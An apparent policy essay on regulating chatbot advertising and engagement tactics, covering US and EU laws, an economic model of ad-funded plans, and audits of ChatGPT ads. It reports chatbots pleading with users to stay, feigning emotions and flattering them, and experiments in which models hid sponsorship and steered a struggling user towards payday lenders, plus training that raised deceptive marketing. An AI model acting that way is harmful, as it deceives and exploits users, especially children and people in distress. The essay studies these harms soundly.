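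The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the clause restricted speech, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025). American courts uphold such a restriction only if the government has a compelling reason for it and the restriction is narrowly tailored to that reason. The EFF doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify the restriction, especially for adults. The enacted law no longer contains the clause.

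The EFF's objection is a serious problem for technical rules in the United States. Curl and Rozenshtein mention that federal courts have blocked California and Hawaii laws against election deepfakes because the laws might also deter satire. The US Constitution protects advertising less strongly than other speech, so courts may be more likely to uphold a restriction on ads than a restriction on what a chatbot may tell an adult.

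Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. The final text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind her "at least every three hours" to take a break. The law does not forbid chatbots from pleading with users to stay, so a chatbot could remind a fourteen-year-old to take a break and then beg her to stay in the next message.

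Newsom signed the follow-up, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. When the user is a child, companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent certain behaviour, including "discouraging the child from taking breaks or suggesting the child needs to return frequently", claiming to feel emotions, claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, flattering the child excessively, and soliciting purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship going (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

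SB 1119 fits the test case best of these rules. A chatbot that begs a child to stay is discouraging a break, and if it adds that it hates being alone, it is also claiming to have emotions. The company doesn't automatically break the law when this happens, because it only has to take reasonable measures to prevent it. Unless a parent changes the settings, the company must also end a child's session after an hour and limit the child to two hours a day.

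SB 1119 is much more lenient on advertising than Senator Markey's bill. Companies may not use personal information from a child's chats to target ads, but they may show her ads based on her "expressed interest in goods or services" in the current session. A child who asks about running shoes can see an ad for them, but if she writes that she feels ugly, the company should not use this to sell her make-up. The line will be hard to draw when she mentions both a product and an insecurity in one message, but the bill shows that a law can restrict harmful ads without banning the rest.

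The transition between the two laws looks badly planned. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder. The bill sets no date for the deletion, so under California's usual rule it happens on 1 January 2027, six months before the new safeguards take effect. During those six months, children may have less protection than they do now.

New York followed on 28 October 2026 with a law against "unsafe" chatbot behaviour towards children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) counts twelve restricted categories, including simulated emotions and flattery. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that feign sadness when young users leave, to guilt them into talking longer. Companies must treat every user as a child until they establish that the user is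 an adult.

The results for the pleading chatbot differ more by the user's age than by anything else:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Plea to an adult | Plea to a 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Banned only if significant harm is likely | Same, but her age can count as a vulnerability |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Not banned; developers assess large-scale manipulation | Same |
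| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed | Not addressed | Probably banned |
| DFA | Proposed | Possibly banned | Possibly banned |
| SB 243 | In force | Allowed | Allowed |
| SB 1119 | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 | Allowed if the company has determined the user's age | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| New York S9051B | Signed | Allowed if the company has established the user's age | Restricted |

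The woman at bedtime can therefore expect little help from current law. Technical rules can protect everyone under every revenue model, but so far legislators have been willing to write strict ones mostly for children. Goutbeek's advertising restrictions, by contrast, would cover adults.

### The motive that remains

Critics reply that technical rules describe symptoms. Albert, Sax and Helberger write in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that manipulative and addictive designs "predictably stem from the incentives of engagement-driven business models". European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, argues in *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) that existing laws fail to deal with the structural roots of such designs, which it identifies as the collection of personal data and the profiling of behaviour.

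A company that still profits from long conversations will look for legal ways to prolong them. Suppose it tests ten responses to a goodbye and finds that openly pleading with users makes them stay 15% longer, while the next best response, a story that breaks off at an exciting point, makes them stay 12% longer. If the law forbids pleading, the company can switch to the story and keep four fifths of the gain. Legislators can then forbid unfinished stories, but the company can run a new test in two weeks.

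The DFA would address some of this by allowing the Commission to extend the list of banned designs and, in Article 29, by prohibiting any conduct that undermines compliance with the rules on digital fairness. The KIDS Act avoids the problem by forbidding whatever is likely to create dependency instead of listing techniques, but this makes it vaguer. SB 1119's list is easier for companies to evade than the KIDS Act's general standard, but it also makes clearer what they have to do.

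Technical rules can also change the motive, contrary to what the critics assume, because penalties affect which behaviour is profitable. Under SB 1119, a court can impose up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If pleading brings in an extra $5 a year per child, a $5,000 penalty makes it unprofitable once the yearly chance of having to pay exceeds one in a thousand. Whether the chance is that high depends on how well regulators can prove what happened in private conversations.

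Despite their diagnosis, Albert and colleagues support technical rules, and they want the DFA to cover the full range of deceptive, manipulative and addictive designs. This seems right, since the motive explains why companies keep inventing such designs but does not make any particular design harder to forbid.

OpenAI's support for SB 1119, which Lecher mentions, gives the critics a better argument. The company has said it does not show ads to users it believes to be under 18, so the law's advertising provisions have little effect on it, and the law leaves its business with adults unchanged. The time limits and the list of forbidden behaviours are a burden, but OpenAI can comply with them without changing how it earns money.

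## The case against restricting advertising

Technical rules leave companies free to sell ads. Several policy groups want companies to keep that freedom, mainly because they think advertising brings AI to people who could not otherwise afford it. They also argue that small firms need online advertising to find customers, and that critics blame advertising for faults chatbots would have without it.

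### Who pays for a free chatbot

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues in *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake* that there is "no free lunch" in AI. It notes that four technology companies are on track to spend more than $600 billion on infrastructure this year. Advertising moves such costs from users to the businesses that want to reach them. If legislators forbid it, the institute expects higher and tighter paywalls, which would hurt the most price-sensitive users. It would rather let companies with different revenue models compete and let users choose.

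Advertising already pays indirectly for much of the investment in AI, because Google and Meta spend their advertising profits on it. A ban on ads only in chatbots would not affect those profits. Google could fund an ad-free assistant from its search ads, while OpenAI has no other advertising business. Such a ban could protect the largest advertising companies from a new competitor, which is perhaps the best argument against it on innovation grounds.

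Simon agrees that free services need another source of money, since contracts with businesses and governments cannot close the funding gap quickly enough. Advertising hasn't closed it so far either, and supplied only about 4% of OpenAI's revenue before the holiday season. Simon also cites an early paper in which Google's founders expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Google has since kept its search engine free for billions of people by selling ads. This supports R Street's argument about access, but it doesn't show that the founders were wrong about bias.

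The argument from access is much stronger against a ban on all advertising than against a ban on profiling, because under a profiling ban a company could still sell contextual ads. The argument's strength against a profiling ban depends on how much less those ads would earn.

### Small advertisers

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), a trade association of advertising companies, speaks for the firms that buy ads as well as those that sell them. NAI (2026) argues that tailored advertising is often the cheapest way into a market, because a firm with a small budget can't afford to reach people who will never buy. NAI (2025) cites a 2024 study in which firms that relied on Meta's platforms had a relative revenue decline of 37.1% without tailored ads. The decline is large, but it is relative to other firms, so some of the lost sales may have gone to competitors.

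Two other popular figures are weaker evidence. NAI reports that small businesses using tailored ads are 16 times more likely to report sales growth, but growing businesses also have more money to spend on ads. R Street reports that 76% of small businesses say losing online advertising would harm their marketing and growth. This measures owners' expectations, and the question was about losing online advertising altogether.

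In *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026) reviewed the economic literature and found the industry's arguments against privacy regulation "poorly substantiated". Many of the studies behind those arguments measure short-term costs to one group, such as merchants, and leave out how markets adapt. The three researchers also found remarkably little evidence that the gains from behavioural advertising reach anyone except the companies that handle the data. Their review is about behavioural advertising, so it does not support a ban on all ads.

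For chatbots, the small-firm argument depends heavily on the wording of the ban. Someone who asks a chatbot for waterproof boots in a wide fitting has already revealed what a small bootmaker needs to know. A ban on profiling would still let the bootmaker buy an ad beside the answer, but the People-First model text would not, because it forbids companies to choose ads based on the conversation.

### Faults that advertising may not cause

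Ambrose opposes a ban on targeted advertising, even for children, because she expects it to reduce the supply of free services, especially for poorer households. This objection is weak for ChatGPT, since OpenAI says it already shows no ads to users it believes to be under 18. It matters more for a small company whose users are mostly teenagers.

Ambrose also thinks critics misunderstand targeting. Companies usually sell advertisers the chance to reach a certain kind of user and keep the personal data to themselves. This addresses the fear that advertisers will read a child's chats, but not the fear that the chatbot company will exploit them, since a company can profit from a child's trust without sharing the chats. In a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, EPIC (2026) warned of commercial intent hidden behind "a neutral yet authoritative friend or confidant".

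EPIC expects a ban on targeted ads to weaken the incentive to build addictive and manipulative chatbots. Ambrose rejects the premise, arguing that research does not support calling chatbot use an "addiction" and that sycophancy reflects what users like. She cites research by Anthropic that found 9% of Claude's answers to be sycophantic. Claude carries no ads, so ads in Claude cannot explain those answers. GPT-4o also became sycophantic before OpenAI sold any ads in ChatGPT.

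These examples are good evidence that chatbots can flatter people without advertising, but only a comparison of similar chatbots with and without advertising could show whether it makes a difference. Flattery is also not harmless just because users like it, since by Ambrose's own account they prefer it even when the advice is bad.

Ambrose wants companies to disclose paid content in chatbots' answers, as search engines and influencers already must. She recommends the labelling duty in Utah's HB 452 as more targeted than an advertising ban. But that law also restricts how companies tailor ads, so her preferred example partly regulates how chatbots earn money.

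### Who funds these groups

Ambrose's employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), publishes the names of donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all sell advertising, as well as Anthropic, which doesn't. The list gives no amounts.

R Street is less open about its donors. The R Street Institute's *About R Street* links to its tax filings and states that it accepts no government money, but names no donors. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, a summary of American tax filings, records $28.3 million from 58 grantmakers between 2018 and 2025. The largest were the Hewlett Foundation ($7.1 million), the Knight Foundation ($2.1 million) and the United States Energy Foundation ($1.9 million). The Packard Foundation's *R Street Institute* lists another $600,000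 grant in 2024 for the institute's work on governance. None of these foundations is an advertising company, but a company that donates directly doesn't report the gift in this kind of filing, so the figures can't rule out money from the industry.

### A model with ads and subscriptions

The economic model by Ji and colleagues gives the argument from access a more precise form. For each of its plans, the company in the model chooses:

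- q, the quality of the answers, which includes the model, the computing per answer and the message limit;
- α, the amount of advertising, from 0 (none) to 1 (the most the product can carry);
- T, the price.

A user who places a value of θ on each unit of useful quality gets a net benefit from a plan of

θq(1 − δα) − T

Here δ is the share of quality that full advertising destroys. An answer becomes less useful if a sponsor influences the recommendation, or if the user withholds details for fear that the company will use them for ads. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, in which 27% said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation.

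The company earns the price plus advertising income of

λqα + r(α − α²/2)

and spends q²/2 on computing. The number λ measures how much more the ads earn when the answers are better, for instance because a better model recognises what the user wants to buy. The number r measures what the company earns for showing ads at all, whatever the quality. Ji and colleagues assume that λ is positive, but they don't estimate its size.

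A user's virtual value is what a unit of useful quality for her is worth to the company, after subtracting the price cuts that stop people with a higher θ from switching down to her plan. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those cuts cost 1 − θ for each user near θ, which leaves

θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

### A simplified case

Take a user with θ = 0.4. Suppose full advertising halves useful quality (δ = 0.5) and earns 0.3 per unit of quality (λ = 0.3), and ignore r for now. Her virtual value is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2.

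With subscriptions alone, providing her with quality q changes the company's profit by

−0.2q − q²/2

This is negative for any q above zero, so she gets nothing. With full advertising, only half the quality is useful to her, but each unit earns 0.3:

−0.2(q/2) + 0.3q − q²/2 = 0.2q − q²/2

The company raises q until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, at q = 0.2. Half of this is useful, so she receives a useful quality of 0.1, which is worth 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 to her. The company charges her 0.03, leaving her a net benefit of 0.01. Her plan is therefore more like ChatGPT Go, which has both a price and ads, than like the free plan.

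By the same calculation, advertising gives everyone with θ between 0.2 and 0.5 a service they would not get from subscriptions alone. People with θ below 0.2 still get nothing useful.

Nobody loses in this version. Losses appear once the company also earns something for merely showing ads. With r = 0.1, the results for four users are:

| θ | Useful quality without ads | Useful quality when ads are allowed | Price without ads | Price when ads are allowed | Net benefit without ads | Net benefit when ads are allowed |
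|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.560 | 0.486 | 0.160 | 0.136 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.250 | 0.225 |

The user at 0.6 pays less for the same useful quality. The user at 0.9 sees a few ads and gets a discount too small to make up for them. The user at 1.0 sees no ads but pays about 3% more for an identical service because her alternatives are worse. Ji and colleagues prove that users on partly ad-supported and ad-free plans are worse off throughout the range of parameters the paper studies. The sum of the company's profit and consumers' benefits always rises in that range, although consumers' share of it can fall.

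A ban on profiling would probably reduce λ. If λ fell from 0.3 to 0.2 in the simplified case, the user at 0.4 would keep her plan, but with half the useful quality. Users between 0.2 and 0.3, a tenth of the public, would lose their service. So the argument from access has some force against a ban on profiling, and how much depends on how well contextual ads replace profiled ones.

### When a limit beats a ban

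An advertising cap lets companies show ads but limits how many they show or how intrusive the ads are. For example, a law might allow at most one ad for every ten answers. In the model, the cap is an upper limit on α.

Ji and colleagues report one setting in which a moderate cap on advertising is best for consumers as a group. In that setting, full advertising destroys 90% of useful quality (δ = 0.9, with λ = 0.5 and r = 0.18). Consumers' total net benefit is 0.0316 with no limit, 0.0417 with a complete ban and 0.0490 with a cap at 0.78. Under the cap, a user shown the maximum advertising keeps about 30% of the quality the company supplies, instead of 10%, and the ads still earn enough to keep people at the bottom on a useful plan.

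An advertising cap that is too tight can leave consumers worse off in total than a complete ban. This happens in this setting as the cap tightens below the best level, because the company stops providing useful service to most people in the lower half while ads still degrade other people's plans.

The simplified case leads to different advice. With δ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, consumers' total net benefit is about 0.047 without a limit and 0.042 under a ban, and slightly restricting unlimited advertising would make them worse off. A legislator would therefore need to know how much ads damage answers before choosing a cap. Ji and colleagues prove that a cap can be the best policy, but they don't estimate whether it would be best for any actual chatbot.

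### What the model leaves out

The company in the model has no competitors, which matters greatly for the argument from access. The company turns people away to protect its premium prices, whereas R Street's reasoning is about who pays for computing. If the company relied on subscriptions alone, cheaper computing would not bring these people back, but competition might.

In an extension, Ji and colleagues represent competition by giving consumers' benefits a weight κ, between 0 and 1, in the company's decisions. The virtual value becomes

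(1 − κ)(2θ − 1) + κθ

For the user at 0.4, this turns positive once κ exceeds one third. At κ = 0.5 it is 0.1, and a company without ads would offer her a useful quality of 0.1, the same as advertising gave her under the monopoly. Advertising would raise that quality to 0.175, but she would no longer depend on ads for access. The extension is a rough approximation because it leaves out how competitors respond to one another's prices and ads.

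The model also leaves out harm from overuse. In the model, better service always benefits the user, even a lonely person who already spends five hours a day with a companion chatbot. In the simplified case, the user at 0.4 gains only 0.01, so even a small harm from overuse could leave her worse off than with no service.

The model's most serious omission for the dispute about behaviour is training. In the model, quality is a single number that the company can only raise or lower, so it cannot train the chatbot to keep people talking or to recommend products more subtly. The damage from a given amount of advertising is also fixed, whereas a real company might accept more damage in exchange for more income. The model is therefore useful for judging how a ban would affect prices and access, but it can't settle whether advertising makes chatbots manipulative.

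### What free users would lose

Goutbeek, who proposes providing effective AI therapy through healthcare, thinks the concern about access "should not be overstated". He adds that going without the therapy is no special injustice if it doesn't work.

This reply overlooks the many people who lack access to mental healthcare. More than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental-health professionals, according to Ambrose. Goutbeek himself observes that a clinical study of psychiatric patients who use a chatbot would require classifying it as a medical device, which makes evidence of a benefit hard to get. His restriction would also affect general assistants that respond to emotional problems. A pupil who uses ChatGPT for algebra could get a lower message limit because other people confide in it, and medical approval would not help her.

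OpenAI offered free users the option to turn off ads and keep using ChatGPT with fewer daily messages. This offer is the most direct evidence of what they would lose if ads were restricted. It doesn't show what OpenAI would do if nobody saw ads, but the company had already provided a free plan without them for more than three years, largely at its investors' expense.

Advertising also earns little per person so far. Before the holiday season, it was bringing in money at a rate of $2 billion a year, or about $1.80 for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't subscribe. Assuming an exchange costs 0.4 cents in computing, this pays for 450 exchanges a year, or slightly more than one a day. Revenue per user varies widely, because ads reached many countries only recently and American users are presumably worth much more to advertisers.

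Moradi and colleagues conclude that earlier privacy rules did not meaningfully harm the supply of free online services. This is somewhat reassuring about a ban on profiling, but chatbots are a harder case because every answer uses computing, while an extra visitor costs a website almost nothing. If advertising income per user keeps growing, free users will also lose more from a ban the longer legislators wait to pass it.

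## Does advertising change what chatbots say?

Free users would lose less from a ban on ads if the ads were making their answers worse. If someone asks a chatbot for a flight to Mumbai, an airline could buy a labelled ad below the answer without changing the answer itself. It could also pay to have the chatbot recommend its flight. Or the chatbot's owner could find that certain kinds of answer bring in more advertising income, and train its next model to produce them without any airline asking.

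Experiments show that a sponsor can heavily bias a chatbot's recommendations if the company running the chatbot allows it. Audits of ChatGPT have so far found ads only beside the answers. Almost no public evidence shows whether advertising income has changed how any company trains its models.

### Flights, study aids and payday loans

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In the main experiment, each model recommended flights for a booking site that earned commission from some airlines. The researchers used the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model and that users normally don't see, to encourage the model to favour those airlines without ordering it to. The model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials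 for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They chose the sponsors at random so that a model's preference for a particular airline would not distort the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight, but every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when models brought up the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

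Two further tests used other products. In one, a student asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve by itself, and the sponsors were study services. In the other, someone in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Four of the best-known models did as follows:

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship of an alternative flight | Advertised a study service | Suggested a payday lender |
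|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

Claude was the only model that almost never suggested the lenders, but it was among the worst at disclosing sponsorship. Anthropic refuses to sell ads, but a travel site can still build an assistant on Claude and instruct it to promote sponsors. A rule on how AI developers earn money would therefore miss such cases unless it also covered the companies that use their models.

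The travel blog View from the Wing argues in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the study shows only that models follow instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one for the customer. These criticisms are fair for the flight test but weaker for the loan test, because the researchers had told the models to promote the lenders only when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude received the same instruction and didn't promote them. But the blog is right that the study isn't evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers users towards sponsors, since the researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves.

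### The size of the commission

Wu and colleagues also measured how models weigh the customer's money against the company's. They describe the log-odds that a model recommends the sponsored flight as

α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁

Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the cheaper one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. α is the model's general tendency to recommend sponsors, β is the weight it gives to the customer's money, and γ is the weight it gives to the commission. If the flights cost $1,350 and $600, the $750 difference is 15% of a customer's wealth if they have $5,000, but less than 0.4% if they have $200,000. At a commission of 10%, the company earns $135 from the expensive flight.

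Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was much less consistent. The result was particularly clear when Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table*. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to about 90%, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% never changed that share by more than five percentage points.

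The instruction biased the model, and the size of the commission hardly mattered. The commission presumably matters to the company, which decides whether to write the instruction. If a law halved the commission, the chatbot would keep recommending sponsors about as often until the company changed its prompt.

Models could also infer a customer's wealth without being given a figure. When the request only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an occupation, models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. A ban on stored profiles would not prevent this, because the hints are in the request itself.

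### How far the numbers can be trusted

Maier and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' main experiments with ten freely downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%, so the effect is not limited to the models in the original study.

The exact percentages are less reliable because both teams used AI models to classify replies. When Maier and colleagues ran three classifiers on the same 1,000 replies, the classifiers labelled 47%, 65% and 71% of them as sponsored recommendations.

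The payday-loan result is even stronger in the replication, where 958 of 1,000 replies from the downloadable models and all 200 from OpenAI's were counted as promoting a lender. But Maier and colleagues counted these by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would count as promotion. They inspected 30 replies and put the rate of such errors below 2%. That sample is too small to establish this, since an error rate of almost 10% could produce no errors in 30 replies.

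Maier and colleagues found that when the user asked for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the downloadable models and to zero for OpenAI's. They conclude that teaching people to write such prompts is the strongest remedy they measured. This seems too optimistic, because telling the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight removes the choice the experiment was meant to test. Users also have to suspect a sponsor before they think of writing such a prompt, and someone looking for emergency money is unlikely to ask for a comparison table.

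Instructions from the company worked less well. Telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer cut its sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. In the original study, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time even after such an instruction. A rule requiring companies to tell their chatbots to put users first could therefore achieve very little, and a regulator would do better to test what the chatbots recommend.

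The role a company assigns to a model may also matter. Wadi and Ma examine "role-induced sponsorship bias" in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026). *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites their paper among other research on advertising to AI agents, which are programs that choose or buy things for people.

### Whether people notice

A biased recommendation does less damage if the user recognises it as an ad. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its answers. They divided 179 participants among versions with no ads, labelled ads and unlabelled ads.

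Participants struggled to detect the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads higher. Once the researchers disclosed the ads, participants called the advertising manipulative and intrusive and said it made the chatbot less trustworthy.

Users' ratings are therefore a poor safeguard against hidden advertising. A company that tested unlabelled ads by asking people to rate the answers might conclude that the ads improved the answers. If it then trained its model on those ratings, it could unintentionally make the model better at hiding ads.

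In the experiment, participants who wanted to change their privacy settings tried to do it by asking the chatbot instead of using the disclosure. A rule requiring a label with a settings link would technically give users control, but many might never find the link.

### Ways to sell an answer

OpenAI auctions the ads below ChatGPT's answers, which doesn't require changing the answers. Based on OpenAI's documentation, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the process as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In a simple auction of this kind, each bid is multiplied by a relevance score. A bootmaker that bids $3 per click and scores 0.8 gets 2.4 points, beating a shoe chain that bids $4 but scores 0.5 and gets 2 points. The bootmaker then pays $2.50 per click, just enough to match the chain's points.

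Computer scientists have also designed auctions for a place in the answer itself. In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), the system prompts the model with the user's question and the winning advertiser's name and text. The model must answer in exactly three sentences, mention the advertiser exactly once and connect the ad with the answer "very naturally" instead of tacking it on at the end. It must also focus on the question and not advertise too much. Even so, connecting the ad naturally makes it more pleasant to read but probably also harder to notice.

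Selling these places is harder than selling search ads. Search advertisers bid on keywords, but a chatbot user's goals can change several times in one conversation. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) adds that the system must find a suitable ad without slowing the reply. If advertisers bid on each question, they might also see private prompts. Researchers are already working on such problems, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) gives developers a benchmark of people's preferences for ads in chatbot answers.

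A company could also sell influence without adding words to the prompt. Researchers can identify patterns of activity inside a model, called features, that correspond to particular concepts, and strengthen or weaken them. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then kept bringing up the bridge in conversations about other things. A company could in principle auction the strength of the feature for an airline or a brand of car. Wu and colleagues note that this method, activation steering, adds very little computation per answer. But someone first has to find features that match the sponsors' products, which is technically difficult.

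An inspector who read the system prompt would find the first kind of paid influence but not the second. A ban on payment for recommendations, such as the one Goutbeek proposes as a fallback, would cover both because it targets the payment.

Some commercial arrangements would be harder to classify. In December 2025, before OpenAI sold any ads in ChatGPT, a paying subscriber who asked about a Windows security feature was shown a link to shop at Target. Gizmodo explained that the link was not technically an ad. Target had recently announced a feature connecting ChatGPT users to its online store. A ban would need to specify whether such a partnership counts as paid influence, even if Target pays nothing for the individual link.

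### What audits have found in ChatGPT

OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) to label ads and keep its answers independent of them. In March it reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is reassuring about how users felt, but it is weak evidence that the answers were independent, because participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment also liked the answers they received until they learned about the ads.

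In August, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, the first large independent audit of ads in ChatGPT. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. They ran more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers and mostly promoted companies instead of individual products.

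The audit supports OpenAI's promise about labels and placement. It provides less evidence about the promise of independent answers, because a chatbot can favour an advertiser in its answer even when the labelled ad appears separately below.

Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see ads. For every additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were 2% lower, or about 18% lower for a $10,000 difference. The researchers could not determine the cause, and the result is not evidence that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people. Still, it complicates the argument that advertising helps people who can't afford a subscription, since they may also see more ads than other users of the same plans. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an October paper by three of the four researchers, also examines who sees ads.

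SE Ranking, a company that sells search marketing tools, ran a larger test on questions with commercial intent. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) covers 50,006 such prompts in the United States. Search Engine Land reports that every ad appeared below the answer and that no answer had more than one sponsored offer.

The share of answers with ads varies widely between studies. It was 26% in SE Ranking's test and 76% for the shopping questions that the marketing company OtterlyAI asked during two weeks in July. The academic audit had fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of prompts, so none of these figures measures how often an ordinary user sees an ad.

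SE Ranking also found that ChatGPT's answers cited the companies advertising below them in only 3.6% of cases, compared with 11.5% in Google's AI Mode, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. The low figure is consistent with advertisers having no influence on the answers, but it could also be low if advertising helped them a little, since companies may buy ads because ChatGPT doesn't mention them. A better test would compare how often ChatGPT cites the same companies before and after they start advertising.

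### Changing rules on targeting and sensitive topics

OpenAI has kept its promise of independent answers in place since February, but has changed many of the rules around it.

During the first American tests, ads in ChatGPT depended on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier interactions with ads. In late August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described ads based on the current conversation and not on past chats or memories. In October, the news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT and found that advertisers could upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs to reach particular users.

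OpenAI responded that such a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target them, and that advertisers can't see who matched. It also said that it usually deletes the uploaded files within 24 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). The lists don't affect what ChatGPT writes, but they make it harder to describe its advertising as purely contextual, because a company could combine what it already knows about its customers with what they are asking ChatGPT at that moment.

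OpenAI has also changed its ad rules on sensitive topics. At launch, it excluded ads near health, mental health and politics. Search Engine Journal reports that in April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, which it called a "more precise approach". By August it also accepted some advertisers in health care, finance and legal services after reviewing each one manually. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules since March.

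Some of this is sensible, because someone who asks how a pension works is not necessarily vulnerable, and blocking ads in every such conversation would block harmless ones too. OpenAI's *Ad policies* also still exclude ads from the conversations that worry critics most, including those involving grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship and "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT". If OpenAI applies these rules properly, the person in the payday-loan experiment would see no ads.

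It is less clear whether OpenAI can apply these rules properly. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how ChatGPT could reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. SE Ranking found ads in its categories for relationships and for news and politics, and more than half of those ads had nothing to do with the prompt. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rules, because the prompts were commercial, and someone looking for a newspaper subscription isn't discussing politics. But the irrelevant ads suggest that the system often misjudges what a conversation is about, so it may also fail to spot a user in distress.

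The changes give some support to Goutbeek's view of voluntary promises. After about two months, OpenAI relaxed a restriction it had presented as part of a careful start, although it had said from the beginning that it would expand as its safeguards matured.

### Advertising income and later training

Advertising could change a chatbot's answers in ways that would not appear in any contract with an advertiser. If a company trained its model on clicks or purchases, the model could learn to mention products more often or to make users feel they need to buy something.

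A laboratory study suggests that advertising could change what chatbots say. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained small models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose by 14%, although the researchers had not asked for deception. The size of the effect could be very different in a general chatbot with human users, because the models in the study were already writing sales pitches and other AI models played the customers.

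The closest example from a commercial product is AdsWorldEngine, a system Microsoft trained to choose ads in Copilot. The system first decides whether an ad would be appropriate, then finds and ranks candidates. In a 20-day trial with real users, advertising revenue per thousand views rose by 22% and ad coverage by 74%, according to *AdsWorldEngine* (2026). So a large company judges a trained AI system partly by advertising income. However, this system selects the ads, and the published results don't show that Microsoft uses the same training for the model that writes Copilot's answers.

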